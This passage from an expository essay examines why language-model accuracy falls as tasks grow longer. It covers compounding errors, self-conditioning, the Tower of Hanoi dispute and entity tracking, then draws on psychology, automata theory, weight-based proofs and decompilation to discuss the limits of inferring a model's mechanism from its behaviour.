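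To explain the rising error rate, the team borrows a model of disordered magnets, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Each output token is either correct or incorrect. The prompt biases every token towards being correct, but each pair of tokens also has a random coupling that makes them more or less likely to have the same status. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of tokens, so beyond some length the couplings outweigh the prompt's bias and a fully correct answer becomes improbable. The team suggests that the couplings arise from attention, which lets a disturbance at one token spread to all later ones. In this model even a correct token can make another one fail, which is necessary for a faster-than-exponential curve.

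The spin-glass model has two parameters, which correspond to β₀ and α, so it can match any curve the formula matches. A good fit therefore doesn't show that such couplings exist. The team calls the model hypothetical and did not measure couplings inside any network. Other mechanisms could also produce a flat curve with a sudden drop, for example an attention lookup that fails at about the same length on every input.

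A better test was to split the task into k shorter ones, prompt the model separately for each, and join the answers. If errors are independent, splitting should make no difference. Under the illustrative values above, splitting the task with k = 3 should raise accuracy on 60 steps from 19% to 96%.

On the Pauli task, splitting extended the range of near-perfect accuracy by roughly a factor of k for both Gemini models when the phase did not count. When the phase counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro still came close to the predicted curves, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below them, which the team attributes to the extra work of dividing and combining. These results are strong evidence against independent errors, but any mechanism whose error rate grows with the length of a single answer would produce the same improvement.

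### Do past mistakes cause new ones?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, scored every step separately, which makes it possible to study what happens after a mistake. Their prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total without writing any reasoning. The model doesn't have to plan or recall anything, so errors must come from carrying out the steps.

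The team tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would have been free of errors at that point. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. A turn counts as correct here if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

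Checking whether errors tend to follow errors can't establish that one causes another, because a first mistake may indicate a hard input. In the table's last column, the error rate immediately after an error is 1.8% instead of 1%, although no error causes another. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100.

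Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Three much larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so length had little effect on them over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

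This is good evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes in these models. That effect does not explain why so few runs of Qwen3-32B were still free of errors by turn 15, because a run stops being error-free at its first mistake, which no earlier mistake could have caused. Self-conditioning affects what happens after that mistake, such as how many of the remaining steps are right and whether the model recovers.

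The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this also shortens the text, so it is weaker evidence than the artificial histories.

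### Errors that do not follow a smooth curve

An older experiment found errors that depend more on the particular input than on its length. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained small transformers to remember one bit. Each input is a series of instructions, each paired with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must output the most recently stored bit.

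The training strings had 512 symbols, and about 80% of their instructions were "ignore". On new strings of this kind, the transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly. But they made occasional errors on strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the last "write" may be hundreds of symbols back. They also made occasional errors on strings with only 10%, where the last "write" is usually very close, so distance can't explain all the errors. The error rate varied greatly between random seeds and between stages of the same training run.

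The LSTM, a recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. For transformers, adding the rarer kinds of string to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 networks then made no detectable errors. Encouraging sharper attention reduced errors about tenfold but never reliably eliminated them. A curve of accuracy against distance, averaged over many strings and seeds, could look smooth even though the individual failures were scattered.

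### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) started a public argument about what a collapse in accuracy means. The study used puzzles to test models that write long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model had to list every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

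As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near the collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were mostly well below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face a fundamental limit.

The drop in accuracy looks sudden partly because it is plotted against the number of disks. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. With an independent error rate of 0.5% per move, accuracy would be 86% with five disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten, which would look like a collapse even though the error rate per move stayed the same.

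Independent errors still don't fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and collapsed at eight disks, which take 255. If its accuracy with five disks was 97%, independent errors would predict 78% with eight. The model also tended to make its first error at around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would give about the same position for both. As in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the error rate seems to depend on the size of the whole task. But a larger tower has more disks to keep track of as well as more moves.

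Critics objected that the experiment had measured limits on output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so it would fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens only if each move took fewer than two tokens on average. The revised version of the study leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and points out that the collapse begins at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first error typically came at about move 40, long before a model could reach the token limit. Random sampling of tokens did not cause the collapse either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when it always chose the most probable token.

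The objection about unsolvable puzzles was more damaging. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, notes that the original experiment included starting positions with no solution, and failure on those is not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and report that most models already fail at the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

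Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues agree that solution lengths are not comparable between puzzles, and suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in training data.

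They also gave the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this supports Sinha and colleagues' view that the models fail at carrying out a plan rather than at finding one. The evidence from the other puzzle tested, Checker Jumping, is weaker because the algorithm they supplied was a search with backtracking. To follow it, a model has to try moves and undo the bad ones, which can take far more steps than the solution itself.

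### A curve for the whole procedure

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The program hardly changes with the number of disks, so the curve for this task should be almost flat. The same model can therefore have a collapsing curve when it lists the moves and a nearly flat one when it writes a program. Writing the program only requires knowing the recursive solution, while listing the moves also requires thousands of correct steps.

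Written reasoning also changes the procedure, because the model makes many passes before it answers instead of one. Sinha and colleagues measured the difference by giving models many words at once and finding how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could handle more than six words. With it, the limits in September 2025 were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four.

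A transformer with a fixed number of layers can in theory add a whole list of numbers, so the limit of about six words does not come from the transformer design. Theorists believe that chains of matrix multiplications need more layers as they get longer. But without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two small matrices, and that chain is far too short for the number of layers to be the obstacle.

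Hou and colleagues measured only the length of the final answer, but the models they studied can also reason in text before answering. The sharp drop may therefore partly reflect how much reasoning a model wrote, or whether it changed its method for longer inputs. Shojaee and colleagues' finding that reasoning gets shorter near the collapse makes this plausible. All three explanations in the table assume that the model follows the same procedure at every length.

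Self-correction adds another unknown. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten has the same curve as a model that makes errors in 0.1% of steps and corrects none. Either model has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps without a lasting error, compared with 69 steps at an uncorrected rate of 1%. The final answers can be used to measure only the net error rate, so an experimenter has to score the written steps to separate errors from corrections. To study a single forward pass, the experimenter has to switch off tools and reasoning and require an immediate answer.

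### What internal study adds

A curve that fits a step-by-step procedure may come from a network that doesn't work step by step. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 study, each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1". The model must then name everything in one box. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, with two worked examples in the prompt. The last row shows the accuracy predicted for a chain of independent steps, each as accurate as the model was after one operation.

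| Operations on the box in question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 91% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| Chain of independent steps | 91% | 83% | 76% | 69% | 63% | 58% | 53% |

The chain's predictions are never off by more than 10 percentage points. But as noted earlier, scoring only fully correct answers can produce a curve like this without any chain of steps, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model updates the contents of the box after each operation.

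The team used probes to look for updates. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token of the question predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in the queried box. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, so the model did not seem to store the contents of all the boxes. If successive layers applied successive operations, earlier states of the box should have been easier to read in earlier layers, but they were not. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, though the probing prompts had no worked examples and so did not exactly match the conditions in the table.

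These results are the basis for the earlier conclusion that the models combine the relevant information only once they reach the question. The models handle removals by marking the removed object itself, whichever box the prompt names. When the team erased this mark from the object's token in CodeLlama-13B, the model often listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information from the box number had no such effect. The shortcut works on the standard test because each object occurs in only one box, so removing it from that box removes it altogether.

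The team used this mechanism to predict errors that the standard test could not reveal, then checked for them. If a hat was in Box 3 and the prompt said to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. If two boxes held the same kind of object and the prompt removed one, CodeLlama-13B left out the other in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When the prompt removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B failed to list it 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B only 1% of the time. The prediction failed for Llama-3.1-70B in this last case, so a global removal mark cannot be that model's whole mechanism.

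Erasing the mark corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two situations, and between 24% and 50% in the last. These errors need only one or two operations, so lengthening the standard test would not have revealed them.

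## What can behaviour alone not settle about a mechanism?

In the box experiments, a language model's accuracy roughly matched what a chain of independent steps would produce, but its internal values showed no sign of such a chain. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1960s, when they tried to infer from reaction times whether people search their memory one item at a time.

### Serial and parallel search

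Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a series of one to six digits, followed by a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They were wrong on only 1.3% of trials, so their accuracy gave little evidence of how they did the task, but their response times rose almost linearly with the number of digits. Each digit added 37.9 ms to a base of 397 ms. In a second experiment, where the students kept the same set of digits for many trials, each digit added 38.3 ms.

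Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 38 ms each. He also inferred that the search continues after a match. If it stopped there, a "yes" would take (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average for s digits and a "no" would take s, so the line for "yes" would rise half as steeply. But for two or more digits, the two lines rose at nearly the same rate.

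The rival hypothesis is a parallel search, in which all comparisons start at once. Response time would then be constant only if every comparison took the same fixed time, a condition psychologists often overlooked. If the times vary, the response comes only after the slowest comparison finishes, and the slowest of six usually takes longer than the slowest of two. Sternberg therefore wrote that a straight line alone is not conclusive. He calculated how fast response time could rise in a parallel search with independent comparison times, and the times he measured rose faster.

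Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this argument leaves out parallel comparisons that share a limited capacity. Suppose a person can complete one comparison every 38 ms on average and divides this capacity equally among all unfinished comparisons, and that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next moment does not depend on how long it has been running. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, but any of the four may finish first, so the first one finishes after 38 ms on average. Each time one finishes, the remaining comparisons share the full capacity, so the next one finishes after another 38 ms on average. All four therefore take 152 ms on average, the same as in a serial search.

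| Digits | Serial search | Parallel search, independent comparisons | Parallel search, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

If the serial comparison times vary in the same way, the two searches also predict the same spread of response times around each average, so more trials of this kind would never tell them apart.

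Townsend concluded that a rising straight line is mainly a sign of limited capacity, whatever causes the limit. A flat line can be much stronger evidence against a serial search, which would produce one only if every comparison sped up by exactly the right amount as digits were added. Some psychologists preferred the serial reading of a rising line because they thought it was simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure and may favour the parallel reading. Practice sometimes makes a search look almost fully parallel, and it is simpler to suppose that a parallel process gained capacity than that a serial process became parallel.

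He also described better tests. In one, the experimenter varies the difficulty of two parts of a task separately. Suppose part A takes 100 ms when easy and 150 ms when hard, and part B takes 120 ms when easy and 170 ms when hard. If the parts run one after the other, making A harder always adds 50 ms. If they run in parallel and the response waits for both, making A harder adds 30 ms when B is easy (150 ms instead of 120 ms) and nothing when B is hard (170 ms either way). Townsend and others had proved that independent parallel processes produce this kind of interaction whenever all of them have to finish.

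The test assumes that each change affects only its own part. In the shared-capacity model, making A harder also takes capacity away from B. The total time is then the total work divided by the capacity, so the two effects add up as they do in a serial search. Townsend therefore recommended combining methods that rest on different assumptions. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, name three properties that researchers have often confused with serial or parallel order: when the process stops, whether its parts influence each other, and how much capacity it has.

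A falling degradation curve shows that something limits the network, but not what. The cause might be a chain of unreliable steps or an attention weight that many tokens have to share. An experimenter can test for two suspected steps by making each harder separately and measuring accuracy. If the steps fail independently and both must succeed, their success rates multiply, so a step at 90% and a step at 80% give 72%. The product is the same whether the steps run in sequence or in parallel, so this test can support the claim that there are two separate steps but cannot show their order.

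### What a finite test leaves open

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a more general limit for sequential machines, which read one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves the machine from one internal state to another, and the state determines the output. For any finite experiment performed on such a machine from outside, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but behave differently in another.

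Suppose a device for the bracket task has correctly judged every string of up to 40 brackets, about two trillion strings. It might keep an exact total, or it might be a clock with 41 positions that moves forward for an opening bracket, backward for a closing one, and answers "equal" whenever the hand is at zero. In a string of 40 brackets the total lies between −40 and 40, so the hand is at zero only if the total is zero. The clock first errs on 41 opening brackets in a row. Testing strings of up to 1,000 brackets would exclude this clock, but not one with 1,001 positions.

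A limit on the number of states removes the difficulty. If we know that the clock has at most 100 positions, we can exclude every such clock by testing strings of one opening bracket, two opening brackets, and so on up to 100. More generally, if two machines with at most n states each ever differ, they differ on some input of at most 2n − 2 symbols.

We can see why by grouping the 2n states of both machines, with two states in the same group if no test of a given length can tell them apart. Before any input, the outputs alone separate the states into at least two groups. Each additional symbol then splits at least one group until no more splits are possible, because if one more symbol splits nothing, longer inputs will not either. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 symbols. For two machines with ten states each and a two-letter alphabet, the experimenter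 has to try all strings of up to 18 symbols, about half a million. With twenty states each, the number is about 550 billion.

A neural network's known size limits how many states it can have, but this limit is usually too large to help. A recurrent network with 64 internal values of 16 bits each could be in any of 2^1024 states. A transformer does not fit Moore's definition because it keeps all earlier tokens available. The comparable guarantee described earlier for fixed-precision transformers also requires impractically long tests.

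Knowing the depth is more useful because it excludes whole procedures. A 12-layer network that tracks 100 permutations cannot be adding one per layer. Width can also exclude procedures. For example, networks with a single hidden neuron counted too well to be using a separate neuron for each symbol. Neither argument requires listing every procedure the network could be using.

Moore's theorem concerns what a machine would output. Knowing the output for every possible input would still not show how the machine produces it, because two machines that always agree may differ greatly inside. For example, one may have many redundant states. Among all machines with the same behaviour there is a smallest one, unique except for the names of its states, but training is not guaranteed to find it. Modular addition with 59 numbers has only 3,481 possible inputs, so it is easy to test a network on all of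 them, but every network that computes the task perfectly will pass, whichever algorithm it uses.

### Success and failure count differently

Li, Guo and Andreas describe the patterns they derived for state-tracking algorithms as "necessary, but not sufficient". A model that runs one of these algorithms must show its pattern, but a model that uses a different mechanism might show it too. They wrote this about patching and probing, which examine a model's internals, so it applies at least as much to a degradation curve, which measures only behaviour.

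In the earlier scoring example, 196 correct answers out of 200 strongly favoured the flat hypothesis over the declining one. The result would equally support an unlisted third mechanism that predicted the same accuracy as the flat hypothesis. If the flat hypothesis was nine times as probable as this mechanism before the test, it is still nine times as probable afterwards, and testing a million more strings of that length would not change the ratio. The result still practically excludes the declining hypothesis, provided its auxiliary assumptions hold, so a failed prediction can exclude a mechanism more firmly than a successful one can confirm it.

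Successful predictions are still useful, because mimicry becomes less plausible if another mechanism has to match the effects of added noise, an extra layer and different kinds of string as well as a single curve. No theorem establishes when it becomes impossible.

### Interventions and proofs

Internal evidence can separate mechanisms that always produce the same answers. For example, Li, Guo and Andreas found that in parity-associative models that track three objects, the internal values for the six possible orders form a triangular prism. One direction encodes the parity, and the three corners of the triangle encode the remaining information about the order. Correct answers alone could not reveal this arrangement. Once it is found, patching can test whether the model uses it.

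Patching and ablation still rely on a sample of inputs. A component may matter on inputs the experimenter did not try. In the bracket networks, for example, attention would have looked nearly irrelevant if tested only on ordinary strings. A proof based on the weights can cover every input. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used such proofs to guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers that report the largest number in a list.

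In a simplified case, a network finds the largest of four whole numbers between 1 and 64. Running it on all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs would prove its accuracy without explaining it. Suppose that the network looks up the largest number through attention, that position plays no part, and that for any two different numbers the larger has a logit at least 5 higher. Checking the logit gap takes only 2,016 comparisons, one for each pair. The lookup formula then gives the largest number a weight of at least 1/(1 + 3e^(−5)), or 98%, in every list.

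If a further check of the weights shows that the network always outputs whichever number receives more than half the attention weight, its answer is right for all 16.8 million lists. The same calculation guarantees correct answers for lists of up to 149 numbers, so it gives a lower bound on the degradation curve at untested lengths. The proof must also allow for rounding in the computer's number format.

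The length of the proof matters because a short proof cannot check every input individually, so it has to exploit some regularity in the weights. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was that a trained network deviates from the idealised mechanism in many small ways. A proof may have to assume that these deviations add up in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

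Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that combine permutations. Earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful guarantee of accuracy, while a more complete one guaranteed high accuracy for many but not all of the networks. A failed proof can therefore reveal that an explanation is incomplete. When a proof succeeds, it shows that the described mechanism is enough for the guaranteed accuracy, but other parts of the network may still contribute to the answers.

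### Turning a transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the algorithm directly in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, then translated the trained models into D-RASP, a version of the RASP language with softmax attention.

The translation has two steps. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector at each position, so the vector is a sum of contributions from different paths through the layers. D-RASP gives each path its own variable. The resulting program computes exactly what the network computes, as long as a fixed linear rescaling can replace layer normalisation. But the program is unreadable, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The program for finding the most frequent character in a string had 56 lines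 for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

The team then removed every line that hardly affected the output and, where possible, replaced learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token". They counted a translation as successful if the short program matched every token of the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs with lengths up to 150. Both networks for the most frequent character shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which compute each character's share of the string and use these shares as logits.

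One extracted program closely resembles the averaging hypothesis from the opening section. The network had to predict which symbols could come next in a correctly nested string at most four brackets deep. Its program attends equally to everything so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. There is only one start marker, so its share after n brackets is 1/(n + 1), which the network can use as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four units, that is, if fewer than four brackets are open. These differences shrink as the string grows, so noise or rounding could still cause errors at lengths far beyond 150.

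Networks trained for maximum depths of two and twelve attended unequally to opening and closing brackets and used more complicated versions of the procedure. Their success on longer strings did not show this difference.

Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks had networks that stayed accurate on longer inputs. These networks could be decompiled, but the others could not. Among seventeen formal languages, fourteen had networks that generalised to longer inputs, and decompilation succeeded for nine of them. It failed for all three languages whose networks did not generalise. If success had nothing to do with length generalisation, all three would still fail about 8% of the time, so the languages alone are weak evidence. Together with the algorithmic tasks, they support a link between a flat curve up to length 150 and the presence of some short program, but they do not show that the curve can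 identify which program it is.

For five languages, the networks generalised but the team could not extract a program. A network might still run a short program that the method misses, for instance because layer normalisation does more than rescale. Huang and colleagues think such cases are uncommon.

They also tried matching programs to the networks on training lengths only. This produced programs for some networks that they had previously failed to decompile, but those programs might not match the networks on longer inputs. For other networks it still produced no program, even though they performed well at the training lengths. Like a curve measured only at training lengths, a program fitted only at those lengths doesn't show how the network behaves on longer inputs.

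The 90% criterion is itself a test of behaviour on sampled inputs. Because the program comes from the weights, it is far more informative than a guess that happens to fit, but it may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten. Anyone using it as a mechanistic hypothesis should check whether those disagreements become more common as inputs get longer.

### Internal explanations may not be unique

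Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The team first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when run alone, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' values. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

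One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its value is the sum of the two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we treat values above 0.5 as true, and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both readings are consistent with the neuron's values, and each could be a step in a different formula for XOR.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas and using a form of activation patching to look for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if replacing those neurons' values always had the same effect on the network as the corresponding change had on the formula. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total. Patching is often the strongest evidence available for an algorithm, but here it supported two rival algorithms equally well.

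As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These counts exaggerate the problem for anyone who only wants to know the algorithm, because they treat the same formula in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so it only weakly constrains what a neuron might mean. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A program for brackets has to work on strings of many lengths, which should rule out many accidental interpretations.

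Larger networks may not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models needs to show why.

If a network contains two redundant circuits, each works alone, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. One remedy is to require the experimenter to show also that the parts left out have no effect. Decompilation faces a similar difficulty because it looks for a small program that is sufficient. Huang and colleagues report that different random seeds and pruning settings can produce different programs, though in practice the programs are often similar.

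### Is prediction enough?

Some researchers would say that behaviour does not need to single out one mechanism. According to instrumentalism, a view in the philosophy of science, a theory is a tool for prediction and does not have to describe hidden reality correctly. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues take this approach to neural networks. They argue that we show understanding of a network if we can predict what it will do on new kinds of input, just as engineers who understand an instrument can state the conditions under which it will fail. In their view, the ability to simulate a network demonstrates understanding as much as the ability to control it does.

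Their bracket networks give this view some support, because some attention patterns predicted a network's rule without causing the network to follow it. A researcher who required a causal explanation of each head would have discarded a useful predictor.

Some researchers have objected that certain interventions activate pathways a network does not normally use, so the resulting explanations misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar reply to their own findings. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions.

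A purely predictive standard is limited by the choice of new inputs. A predictor that works across 270 similarly trained networks may fail for one trained differently, and it is hard to know when without a causal account. Two networks that give the same output on every tested input may also respond differently to fine-tuning, a coarser number format or, as with the sorting networks, the removal of a layer.

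The evidence needed depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a network will stay accurate on strings of up to 10,000 brackets, successful predictions on varied strings of that length are the right evidence, and whether the network averages or counts doesn't matter. If the claim is that the network keeps an exact total, the experimenter must also find that total in the network's internal values and show that changing it changes the answer. Repairing a network also requires this causal evidence, because strengthening a pattern that merely predicts a rule may not strengthen the rule.
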